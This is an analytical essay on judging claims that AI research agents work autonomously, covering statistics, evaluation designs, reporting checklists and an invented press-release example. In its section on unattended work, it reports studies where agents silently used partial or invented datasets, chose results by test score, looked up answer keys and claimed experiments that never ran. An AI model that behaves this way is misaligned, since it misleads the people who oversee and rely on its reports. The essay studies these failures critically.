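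Chance probably doesn't explain the whole improvement in the automated score. The first recipe from the conversation beat the loop's final recipe by 0.136, more than twice the 0.054 difference between the loop's best result (0.508) and its score when it later tried to return to that approach (0.454). But another autonomous run might have followed up its own note about LoRA, and we can't tell from one run how often that would happen.

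It is also unclear how much of the improvement was due to a human. The researcher's advice was generic, and Prolific suggests building such check-ins into the software. If a script that sent "take stock and propose something new" every ten experiments worked equally well, the researcher's effect measured against it would be about zero. The conversation and the loop also differed in structure as well as in the message, since only the loop went through a fixed cycle of experiments. A better test would send the loop the same message automatically and compare it with a loop that received only "carry on".

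### How many runs a comparison needs

Language models generate text partly at random, so agents that start from identical instructions can end up with different results. Suppose a human message raises a system's chance of success from 50% to 70%. If the team runs the project once with the message and once without, there is a 35% chance (0.7 × 0.5) that only the run with the message succeeds. There is also a 15% chance that only the run without it succeeds, which would make the message seem harmful, and a 50% chance that both runs have the same result.

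The number of runs needed in each group to detect such a difference reliably is approximately

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For 50% and 70%, n is about 90, so the team needs 180 runs. If each takes eight hours, like Prolific's loop, that is 60 days of computing on one machine. Testing ten messages separately against the same comparison group would take 990 runs. Dramatic effects are much cheaper to detect, and fewer than ten runs per group would be enough for a message that raised success from 10% to 90%.

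Laboratory work is harder to multiply than computing runs, which can be done in parallel. The agents' part of the Virtual Lab cost a few hundred dollars, so 180 runs might cost tens of thousands of dollars. But if each run produced 92 designs, as the original did, someone would have to make and test more than 16,000 proteins to learn which runs had succeeded.

A team can't always return to the moment before a human message and rerun an experiment without it. Luthra and colleagues point out that physical experiments often share a single instrument and sample, that access may be scarce, and that measuring can permanently alter the sample. The three sessions at Brookhaven don't count as repeats of each other either, because the scientist pursued different aims in each and the setup improved along the way.

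A team in this position can still rerun the parts that involve only data. It could give the analysis agent the recorded X-ray images many times, without the scientist's remark about an extra peak, and count how often the agent finds the peak anyway. This would take few resources and would test one of the best-documented human contributions in the project. It would not show what the instrument would have recorded without the remark, because the agents might then have measured different positions, for which there is no data.

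## Why little human input does not prove competence

Teams usually quote a low human share because it seems to show that their system could have done the research by itself. Written out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. People wrote only about 1% of the project's text.
2. Therefore people had little influence on the result.
3. Therefore the agents would have reached the same result without them.
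4. The result is correct.
5. Therefore the system can reliably produce correct results of this kind alone.

The facts about the text and the correctness of the result can be checked. The other three lines are inferences, and any of them can fail. A few words can have a lot of influence, as Schwartz's 18-word correction did. People may have influenced only a small part of a project, but one the agents would have got wrong. And agents that could have reached one correct result alone may fail at the next nine problems.

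### Two systems with the same share

Suppose two teams build systems for the same kind of research problem. In a run of each system, a scientist writes 1,500 words of help and the agents write 148,500, so the human share of words, h, is 1%. Both teams then run their systems many times, with and without the scientist.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Human contribution share with help | 1% | 1% |
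| Success rate with help | 62% | 60% |
| Success rate alone | 60% | 5% |

A report of one successful project would look the same whether the system hardly needs the scientist or nearly always fails without one.

A reader may at first think a system is equally likely to be A or B. A success with help has a probability of 0.62 for A and 0.60 for B, so it raises the chance that the system is A from 50% to only 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.60), or 51%. If the system instead succeeds once without help, the chance rises from 50% to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05), or 92%. Five unaided runs would nearly settle which system it is, because System A has a 91% chance of succeeding at least twice and System B has a 2% chance.

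A few decisions are enough to create System B, so it is less contrived than it may look. Suppose the agents reach four points where they must choose between two plausible options, and any wrong choice ruins the project. On their own, they choose at random. If they succeed 60% of the time when the scientist makes all four choices, they succeed only 0.6 × (1/2)⁴ = 3.75% of the time without the scientist. The scientist can make those choices in four short sentences and use the remaining words for thanks and formatting.

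The share can also make a good system look bad. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They describe one agent, with the same model and tools, at five levels of autonomy. From lowest to highest, the user operates the agent, collaborates with it, advises it, approves its actions or only observes. If System A's developers made it ask permission before every action, the human share would rise, but the agents would be just as capable. Zou's choice to intervene little in the Virtual Lab lowered the share without making those agents more capable.

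### Why people may write so little

Human input may be low because nobody was paying attention. Feng and colleagues warn that users who only have to approve an agent's actions can lose interest and approve them carelessly. Their approvals look the same in a transcript as those of a scientist who studies each proposal, but only the scientist would stop a bad experiment.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study for OpenAI, analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision.

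The scientists did not necessarily accept the other two-thirds blindly. Much of that output was presumably fine, and they may have checked some of it without saying so. 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a Chinese news report on the study, says that the team also surveyed 251 of the scientists. About 45% said that the time they had to spend checking or correcting answers limited the answers' value. Any of this work done outside the chat would not appear in the messages.

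Liao and colleagues also found that, within the same scientific task, scientists followed up more often on requests that needed greater expertise. The model may make more mistakes on those requests, or the scientists may care more about them. Either way, a low human share on routine work is a poor guide to how much help the same system would need on expert work. The study covers people chatting with an assistant, not a multi-agent pipeline. 许 also notes that software classified the messages without human verification, and that the participants were all interested in using AI and so may trust it more than most scientists do.

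An expert can keep the human share of words low by knowing exactly what to say. Suppose System B's success rate rises from 5% to 60% when a specialist advises it, but only to 8% when a newcomer writes the same number of words. The human share is 1% in both cases. A laboratory that adopts System B after reading about the specialist's project will get the newcomer's results unless it has its own specialist.

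Little human input may also mean that the task was easy. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyzed about 207,000 research sessions. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists used Claude most for work it already did well and less for the problems they considered hardest. The projects people hand to agents are therefore not a random sample of research. If a system working alone succeeds in 90% of routine analyses and 10% of open problems, and nine out of ten of its projects are routine, its overall success rate is 82%, far above the 10% that someone with an open problem should expect.

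A detailed specification also makes a task easier. If a scientist writes a twenty-page protocol before the run, the agents have little to ask about. They may then work alone for a week, but the result depends on their ability to follow a protocol, which is a much narrower skill than designing one.

Finally, the team may have reported only its best run. If System B runs alone 45 times, there is a 90% chance that at least one run succeeds, and the team could publish that run with a human share of zero.

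### Unattended work that looks sound

Inferring competence from a low human share also assumes that the result is correct. This is harder to check when people stay out of the work, because they may have only the agents' own account of it.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two systems that can produce a machine-learning paper without human help, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist-v2. They invented a task in which a program has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of colored shapes. The task had never appeared on the internet, so the systems' language models could not have memorized the answers.

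In one experiment, Luo and colleagues tested whether Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2 cheated by using the test data. They reversed 20% or 30% of the labels at random, which limits accuracy without cheating to about 80% or 70%, so a higher score would mean that something had gone wrong. They found no sign that either system had looked at the test data. But in one run with a 70% limit, Agent Laboratory reported 71%, and its code showed that it had used only part of the data. In another run it made up a dataset, which was described in the logs as a way to work faster. It mentioned neither change in the finished papers. The AI Scientist-v2 also used partial or invented datasets in several runs, and sometimes left this out of the paper.

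In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues examined how the systems choose which of their results to write up. They took five candidate studies that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data, then swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. Researchers are supposed to save test data for a final check, not use it to choose between methods. Both systems favored candidates with high test scores, even when their training and validation results were weak. Choosing this way tends to select results that scored well by chance, and a log of human interventions would not reveal it because the systems made the choice themselves.

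The systems made other poor choices that a reader could easily miss. When Luo and colleagues offered Agent Laboratory 20 datasets in random order and asked it to choose four, it made a selection in 945 of 1,000 runs. In 82% of those, it took the first four on the list. A finished paper would name the four datasets but would not show that the system had chosen them by position.

Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for these problems. The model was right in 51% of cases, about the same as chance, when it had only the finished paper, and in 74% when it also had the logs and code. A human reviewer might do better, but can't find a problem in a paper that omits the evidence. A supervisor who writes nothing and reads only the final paper has the same difficulty.

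Both systems ran on models that are now old, so newer agents may make these mistakes less often. But stronger agents apparently still report work they haven't done. Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026) describes a test of nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra, on open research questions from US national laboratories. None of the 135 submissions met all of the experts' requirements, 114 failed an integrity check, and several agents claimed to have run experiments that never took place. The article is a machine-written summary of a report in The Decoder, so its details deserve some caution.

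Less blatant mismatches are also common. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use "claim drift" for an unresolved mismatch between a claim and the sources, code or experiments meant to support it. They built a research system to keep claims tied to evidence and audited it on three computer science topics. Its drift rates were 3.6–16.7%, and three other systems did worse in every comparison.

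Even the low end of that range adds up over a whole paper. If each of a paper's 20 claims has an independent 3.6% chance of drift, the chance that all 20 are sound is 48%. With a 16.7% chance of drift per claim, it is under 3%.

Good logs alone do not solve the problem. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* points out that a conflict between an agent's account and the log is found only if an auditor compares the two. Sometimes that comparison comes late. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) mentions an autonomous system for making new materials whose claims about novelty and yield were corrected and disputed after it had finished its work.

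### What 936 agents did with little supervision

Most evidence about low human input comes from single projects that teams chose to publish. A study from November 2026 is much broader. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) lists 43 authors, and *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the study in detail. For twelve weeks, 35 human-run laboratories operated 936 agents, which shared a preprint server and a chat workspace. People chose the topics and provided hardware and money, but they were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. The agents wrote 936 studies, so the human share of the text was presumably tiny.

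Much of the work was careful. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. The agents reported support for their main hypothesis in only 22.6% of the studies, which suggests that they weren't hiding failures. Some agents also recalculated headline findings from the saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested.

But a paper can report a number that matches its output file and still be wrong about what the number means. The agents founded a journal, and its agent editor read the code behind three submissions. Each had a serious flaw, and one program looked up the answer key. After a warning from the editor, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and was no longer statistically significant. Agents also treated a non-significant result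 as proof of no effect in 68% of 552 abstracts with null results.

The journal's text-only referees had trouble telling good work from bad. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because the authors had disclosed the limitation. All 21 text-only AI judges that the researchers tried failed a basic check that used text with its words scrambled.

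AI judges have a similar problem with research ideas. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports how 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Automated evaluators agreed only weakly with them. A model trained on the scientists' ratings did much better, so AI judging may well improve. For now, a team that lets standard models grade its agents' papers has little independent check on them.

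Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the research in the 936-agent study was more rigorous than humans' but had far fewer novel concepts. The rigor finding comes from two Gemini models that compared 202 agent studies with matched human preprints. The models read only the text, a method that worked very badly elsewhere in the study, which casts doubt on the rigor finding. On a ten-point scale, they rated the agent studies 2.01 points higher for experimental rigor and 0.39 points lower for novelty.

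The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Studies from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints. The replication process probably explains why the first laboratory did better, since the rule against human help was the same in every laboratory and can't account for the difference.

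The evidence on novelty is stronger. It comes from continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones:

| | Agent studies (125) | Human papers (166) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. Major conferences, which select for novelty, had accepted all of the human papers, whereas the agent studies had passed no such filter. Rejected human papers would probably have looked less impressive. Still, the gap is large, and it affects what a team can mean by saying that its system does research alone. Most of these agents stopped after diagnosing a problem in a test setup they had built themselves.

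### When little input is good evidence

Low human input can support a claim of competence if someone independent checks the result and the team reports every attempt. Readers then know that the successes are real and how often they happen. People might still have supplied the difficult part, but if their input was small enough, there is a mathematical limit on how much it could have mattered.

Suppose that everything a person contributes during a run amounts to k yes-or-no answers. Now replace the person with a coin. The coin gives the same k answers with probability 1/2ᵏ, and whenever it does, the agents do as well as they did with the person. So

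success rate with a coin ≥ success rate with the person / 2ᵏ

If the agents succeed 60% of the time with three yes-or-no answers from a person, they would succeed at least 7.5% of the time with coin flips in place of those answers. With ten answers, the guaranteed rate drops to 0.06%. With 1,500 words of free text, which could contain thousands of bits, it is practically zero. The argument therefore gives a useful guarantee for a project with a handful of approvals, but not for one where people wrote 1% of 150,000 words.

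A less formal argument also applies to open problems. If nobody knew the answer beforehand, the person can't simply have given it to the agents. A recent example is the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open question about quantum computers. It implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

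In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the company's research system found the proof on the third day of a run, using an Anthropic model that is not public. Scott Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have read and understood it.

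Readers can know the proof is correct without trusting the agents' account or any word count. However, Lean checks only the formal statement it receives, so people still have to make sure that this statement is the theorem they care about. Torres reports that the Lean version in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication did not fully match the stated theorem. The experts also read the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, which is a further safeguard.

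The proof shows that the system can solve a very hard problem at least once. To know how reliably it does so, we would need to know how many other open problems the company gave it and how many times it tried each one. Even if this was the only attempt, its success rules out only success rates below 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. System B's rate is just high enough not to be ruled out. After n successes and no failures, the lower confidence limit on the success rate is 0.05^(1/n), so it takes 29 successes in a row to establish a rate above 90%.

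Mathematicians may not care much about a low success rate. If a system finds a proof in one run out of twenty and the proof checker Lean rejects the other nineteen attempts, the failures use only computing time. The agents and the checker together are quite reliable, even though the agents alone are not. Few other fields have anything like Lean, and a 5% success rate would be much more expensive in a protein laboratory.

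### Measuring what the system can do alone

The most direct support for a claim of competence is an unaided success rate. Feng and colleagues propose a test, called an assisted evaluation, that also measures how much help a system needs. They present it as a sketch, and it goes as follows:

1. Choose a set of tasks and a pass mark, T.
2. Run the agent with no user involvement. If it reaches T, it gets the highest autonomy level.
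3. If it falls short, run the tasks again with a user who only approves or rejects actions.
4. If it still falls short, let the user give feedback and direction, and keep adding involvement until the agent reaches T.
5. Use the record of what the user did to assign the autonomy level.

The user may be a person or another AI agent. A full evaluation can take five rounds, so the evaluator may start at the level the agent seems likely to pass and work up or down from there.

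This would separate the two invented systems if T were 50%, because System A would pass alone and System B would not. But the result depends heavily on the pass mark, T. At 61%, System A would need help to pass, and System B would fail even with help. The success rate at each level of help would be more informative than the final grade, and the evaluator has to measure it anyway.

Repeating the tasks also gives the agent extra chances to pass by luck. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing each task, with or without help, and must complete at least 12 of 20 to pass a round. It has a 25% chance of passing any one round, but a 77% chance of passing at least one of five. The evaluator would then credit the help for a success that was due to chance. More tasks per round would reduce this risk. The user should also be new to the tasks, since someone who has watched the agent fail already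 knows where to step in.

In Feng and colleagues' design, the user helps when the agent asks. An agent that doesn't detect its own mistake won't ask for help with it, so the tasks need answers that someone can check without relying on the agent's report.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks people gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate also varied a lot by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. A team that tested the agents only on monitoring would greatly overestimate their ability on other work.

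These figures are much more direct evidence of competence than a share of words, but they cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. If researchers hold back the tasks they expect the agents to fail, 46% is too high for research tasks of that length in general. And if they have been handing over harder tasks as the agents improve, the rise from 23% understates the progress.

A research project usually needs several such tasks to go right. Suppose it needs three in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success. The agents would complete the whole project alone about 10% of the time. If a researcher can rescue any failed task with a 50-word hint, every project succeeds, and the researcher writes an average of 81 words per project. If the agents write 50,000 words per project, the human share is less than 0.2%, even though the system would fail about 90% of the time without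 help.

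## What to report and how to check a claim

A low human share, h, is much easier to interpret when the team publishes a few other facts with it. Most are easy to record during a project but hard to reconstruct afterwards.

| Item | What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rule | The unit, the period, and whether the count includes standing instructions, code, hidden reasoning, failures and rereading | Shares are comparable only under the same rule |
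| People | Who took part, in what role, for how many hours, and how well they knew the subject | Someone with less knowledge may get worse results from the same system |
| Work outside the run | Trial runs, equipment, laboratory work, editing, and the choice of which result to publish | The transcript contains very little of it |
| Interventions | A separate count of approvals, restarts, answers, corrections and changes of direction | One change of direction can matter more than fifty restarts |
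| Attempts | Every run the team started, how each ended, and how the team chose the one it reports | Nobody can calculate a success rate from the successes alone |
| Checking | Who or what checked the result, against which standard, and how independently | Agents can finish a project and still be wrong |

Expertise is on the list partly because it affects h directly. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analyzed in June 2026, a typical prompt from a novice led to about 600 words of output, and one from an expert to about 3,200. If every prompt were 50 words long, h would be 7.7% for the novice and 1.5% for the expert. Novices also succeeded less often, with hard evidence of success, such as passing tests, in 15% of their sessions, compared with 28–33% for people rated intermediate or higher. Claude rated people's expertise from the same transcripts, which may exaggerate these differences.

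A report should count each kind of intervention separately because people step in for very different reasons. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports why people interrupted Claude Code. In 32% of cases they supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person already had enough help to continue alone. In a single total, a scientist who catches a serious error would appear as involved as one who is tired of waiting.

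### Intervention and completion rates

Two simple rates can go alongside these counts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, a survey of agents for chemistry, define the mandatory human-intervention rate as

R_H = N_gate / N_decision

N_decision is the number of consequential decisions in the workflow. N_gate is the number of mandatory gates, the points where the ordinary workflow can't continue until a person acts. A required approval before an instrument runs is a gate. Monitoring the agents, inspecting their work afterwards, setting the initial constraints or having an emergency stop doesn't count as a gate if the agents can otherwise proceed.

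If a project involves 200 consequential decisions and the agents must wait for a person at ten of them, R_H is 5%. This rate can understate human influence. If the agents must wait only for a person to choose which disease to work on, R_H is 0.5%, although that choice determines what the other 199 decisions are about. The rate can also overstate human influence, because it is still 5% if the person always agrees with the agents at those ten decisions.

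R_H also leaves out all voluntary help. If a scientist corrects the agents fifty times but they never have to wait for a person, R_H stays at zero. The Brookhaven audit attributed 557 decisions to the scientist, but R_H would count only those the agents had to wait for. The denominator is somewhat arbitrary too, since "choose the solvent and temperature" could be one decision or two. A team can avoid most of these problems by listing the gates and what the person decided at each. For many projects, the list would fit on a page.

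The second measure is the loop-completion rate. For N attempts, it is

R = (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_N) / N

where C is 1 if the agent completes a feedback loop without a mandatory gate and 0 if it doesn't. Li and colleagues distinguish three kinds of loop. In a computational loop, the agent uses results from software to revise something important, such as a candidate molecule or a plan. In a physical loop, it also designs and runs an experiment and uses what happens. In a scientific-agenda loop, it uses accumulated evidence to choose and pursue new questions. They found no system that had demonstrated an agenda loop.

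A single required human check sets the completion rate, C, to zero, so C can change a lot even if the agents stay the same. AutoLabs, a system that writes and corrects procedures for laboratory equipment, requires a person to verify each procedure before execution. Its completion rate for physical loops is therefore zero, however good the procedures are. If the developers dropped the check, the rate might jump to 90% with the same agents, but the laboratory would be less safe.

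An agent can also complete a loop and get the wrong answer. If an agent completes 30 loops in 40 attempts and experts confirm 12 of the results, its completion rate is 75% but its unaided success rate is 30%. Li and colleagues therefore keep autonomy separate from competence.

They also turn completion rates into an autonomy level, the highest level an agent reaches in at least a chosen fraction of attempts. An agent that closes computational loops in 95% of attempts and physical loops in 70% is at level 3 if the required fraction is 60%, and at level 2 if it is 90%. Anyone who quotes a level should therefore give the required fraction and the kind of task.

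### Rating difficulty along with independence

Robotics engineers ran into a similar problem. In 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a series of workshops on how to describe the autonomy of unmanned vehicles and other robots. The workshops led to *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007), which rates a robot's independence from people together with the complexity of its mission and of its environment. Huang and colleagues use a washing machine to show why independence isn't enough, since it needs nobody during a wash cycle but isn't highly autonomous in any interesting sense.

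Each of the three ratings is a weighted average of more specific measures, such as the percentage of a mission that the robot plans and carries out itself. An evaluator could average the three ratings to get one number, but Huang and colleagues warn that it would probably be oversimplified. In an invented example, a program that sorts clean images scores 10 for independence, 2 for mission and 1 for environment, while an agent that helps run a new experiment scores 3, 6 and 4, yet both average 4.3.

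A research team could borrow ALFUS's three headings. The "mission" is the research problem, which may be routine or open, and the "environment" may be a tidy dataset or an instrument whose signal drifts, as in the diamond laboratory. ALFUS also says prior knowledge can make a mission easier to plan, so a twenty-page protocol would lower the difficulty rating.

The detailed ALFUS measures, which include terrain and sea state, don't transfer to research. The time a skilled person would need for a task is a rough but usable measure of its difficulty, and OpenAI used it when it reported its agents' success on two-to-four-hour tasks. For aspects of difficulty that time doesn't capture, a short description of the problem and the materials is probably more honest than a score.

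### What the code permits and what people do

An outsider can sometimes check a claim about autonomy without seeing a transcript. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, read the source code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for multi-agent systems. Three raters scored each application on five attributes:

- the actions the agents can take
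- the environment they can affect
- how far the developer has fixed or limited the agents' interactions
- when the agents must consult a person
- how well people can see what the agents are doing

AutoGen has a setting that controls whether an agent asks for human input at every step, only when it is about to stop, or never. Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy rating for human involvement, which means that their agents never consult the user.

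The raters agreed fairly well on this attribute, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.65, so code inspection seems a reasonable way to find out whether gates exist. It also takes few resources and doesn't require running a potentially harmful agent. The raters agreed much less on the range of possible actions, with a kappa of 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools outside the framework.

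Inspecting the code can't show how people use the system. Cihon and colleagues note that one agent may talk to the user while running many others that never do, so a system with a person "in the loop" can still do most of its work unseen. Users can also change the settings. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, which would look like low autonomy in an inspection. But Anthropic found that newer users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

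The more experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving every step and started watching for problems instead. Their mandatory intervention rate would fall while their voluntary rate rose, so a team that reported only the mandatory rate would make these users look less involved than they were.

Anthropic also measured how long Claude worked before it stopped. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. A company could truthfully report either the median or the 45-minute figure, which is about sixty times longer. Duration is also an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner. Agents have since run for far longer, including for 11 days in the Fermat project.

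The study's most persuasive figures come from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions alone could have meant that people had stopped paying attention, but that is less likely when success is also rising. However, Claude made many of the study's classifications, and a person may review an agent's work somewhere Anthropic can't see.

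A team that has both the code and the logs should use the code to show where the agents had to stop for a person, and the logs to show what people did.

### Evidence instead of an autonomy score

The August 2026 survey *Autonomous Research Agents* gives a practical reason for not relying on a single autonomy number. One coder had assigned autonomy levels to the systems, and a second coder independently labeled a random sample of ten. They agreed on the autonomy level for only 50% of the sample, but on the released artifacts for 90%. (Artifacts here are the code, prompts, random seeds and execution records that let others inspect or repeat a run.)

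The second coder saw only abstracts, which may explain some of the disagreement. Still, a precise score conveys little if careful readers can't agree on the level. The survey therefore uses the levels only as rough labels, and reports whether released material supports a claim of autonomy or the claim rests on the developers' word.

This distinction is useful for the nine systems that the survey placed at the "closed-loop" level, where results feed back into the next step. All nine would get the same number on an autonomy scale, but their feedback differed. For one, the released material gave no evidence of how the feedback worked. For seven, it showed real feedback, but an internal score or automated reviewer drove the next step. Only CAMEO, a materials-science system that predates language-model agents, used an outside check (a physical measurement) to decide what to try next.

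"Artifact-backed" means a reader can inspect the evidence, which may still be wrong or incomplete. Of the 24 systems the survey examined, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released seeds or execution records. These figures measure only availability, since nobody tested whether the code would run again.

Under the survey's stricter reporting checklist, researchers should give the number of attempts, the rule for selecting results, and a record that includes the seed, prompts, tool calls, model and outputs. Excerpts from a transcript don't qualify. Teams that report h should meet the same standard, because nobody can check the word count of a whole conversation from excerpts.

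### What authors have to disclose

Journals and conferences have begun to ask for some of the same information. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) argue in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that these scientists are responsible for overseeing the agents, disclosing what the agents did, and answering for the research after publication. The disclosure should describe the agents' precise contributions, such as whether they designed or carried out experiments, and identify the system, model and version. It should be prominent and free of needless jargon. The rules in *AI and authorship* also require the provider, the dates of use and the specific tasks, but none of the items listed here is a percentage.

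Resnik and colleagues consider very low human involvement a problem. They say people who contributed too little to qualify as authors should contribute more, preferably from early in the project. If that didn't happen, someone might still audit the data or reproduce an experiment. One objection is that constant oversight defeats the purpose of agents that can work alone. They reply that researchers shouldn't sacrifice accountability and reproducibility for efficiency, especially while agents still make mistakes and violate instructions.

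This argument is strong when the agents' own account is the main evidence for a result. It is weaker for a mathematical proof that Lean has checked, because supervising every step would add little. In either case, the disclosure should include the hours people spent reading and testing, since h barely reflects them.

Agents4Science, the conference for papers written mainly by AI, told human co-authors that they could offer ideas, check outputs and give feedback, but that agents should do the coding, figures and writing. It asked people to document their contributions clearly. Its website listed the Virtual Lab among the tools authors could use. But the conference excluded papers that relied substantially on laboratory experiments by human authors, so the Virtual Lab's own nanobody study would probably not have been eligible.

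The conference's checklist has four bands for each of four stages. It is better than one overall percentage because it shows where people were involved. Bianchi and colleagues found more human involvement in forming hypotheses and designing experiments than in analysis and writing. But a percentage of "contribution" has no defined unit, and a co-author who supplied the one idea that made a paper work could reasonably tick almost any box.

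The form also had an optional section on the AI's limitations, where many authors described invented references, faulty code and exaggerated claims. Only about 44% of the complete submissions had no suspect references in the organizers' automated check. A description of what went wrong and an independent check are more useful to a reader than a more precise percentage for the human share.

### Checking a claim of "99% autonomous"

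Suppose a company issues a press release headed "99% autonomous AI discovers additive that extends battery life". The company and all its figures are invented. A journalist asks six questions and gets these answers:

1. *What is the 99% a share of?* Words in the transcript of one run. The agents wrote 198,000 and a chemist wrote 2,000. The count leaves out another 6,000 words of instructions that the chemist wrote for this project. Including them raises the human share from 1% to 3.9%.
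2. *Who took part?* One chemist with 15 years of experience in batteries, who spent about 60 hours on the project and read every summary.
3. *What did people do before and after the run?* The chemist chose the problem and spent two weeks testing instructions. Afterwards, laboratory staff made and tested the eight additives that the agents ranked highest.
4. *What did the chemist do during the run?* Sent 46 messages, consisting of 20 approvals that the agents had to wait for, 14 restarts, eight corrections and four changes of direction. With 250 consequential decisions in the log, the mandatory intervention rate is 8%. One change of direction ruled out a whole group of additives, and the agents then turned to the group that contained the winner.
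5. *How many attempts were there?* The chemist supervised 12 projects, three of which produced an additive that worked. The company also ran ten projects with no help and the approvals switched off. Eight ran to the end, and one produced an additive that worked.
6. *Who checked the result?* The company's own laboratory. Six battery cells with the additive lasted 18% longer on average than six without it. Nobody compared it with the best additive already on sale, and no outside laboratory has repeated the test.

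The 99% figure is accurate for the words in the run, but the headline uses it to describe autonomy. The chemist approved 20 steps and may have made the most important decision. The company would have to rerun the project without the chemist's message to find out whether the agents would still have reached the same additive.

The ten unsupervised projects are the best evidence about what the system can do alone. Their loop-completion rate is 80%, but their success rate is only 10%, with a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 45% because there are so few projects. The supervised success rate is 25%, with an interval of about 5% to 57%. These intervals are too wide for the company to tell yet how much the chemist's supervision helped.

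The evidence supports a statement like this:

> Our AI system proposed an additive that made six battery cells last 18% longer than six cells without it, in tests at our own laboratory. A battery chemist chose the problem, wrote the agents' instructions, approved 20 steps and redirected the search. Three of the 12 projects that the chemist supervised produced a working additive, as did one of 10 unsupervised projects. The agents wrote 99% of the words exchanged during the run, not counting the instructions. No outside laboratory has repeated the tests.

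A suitable headline would be "AI system and chemist find additive that extends battery life in early tests." It leaves out the 99% figure, which matters less to most readers than whether the additive works.

If the company wants to advertise what the system can do alone, it needs to run more unsupervised projects. Ten successes in 100 projects would still be a 10% success rate, but the interval would narrow to about 5–18%.
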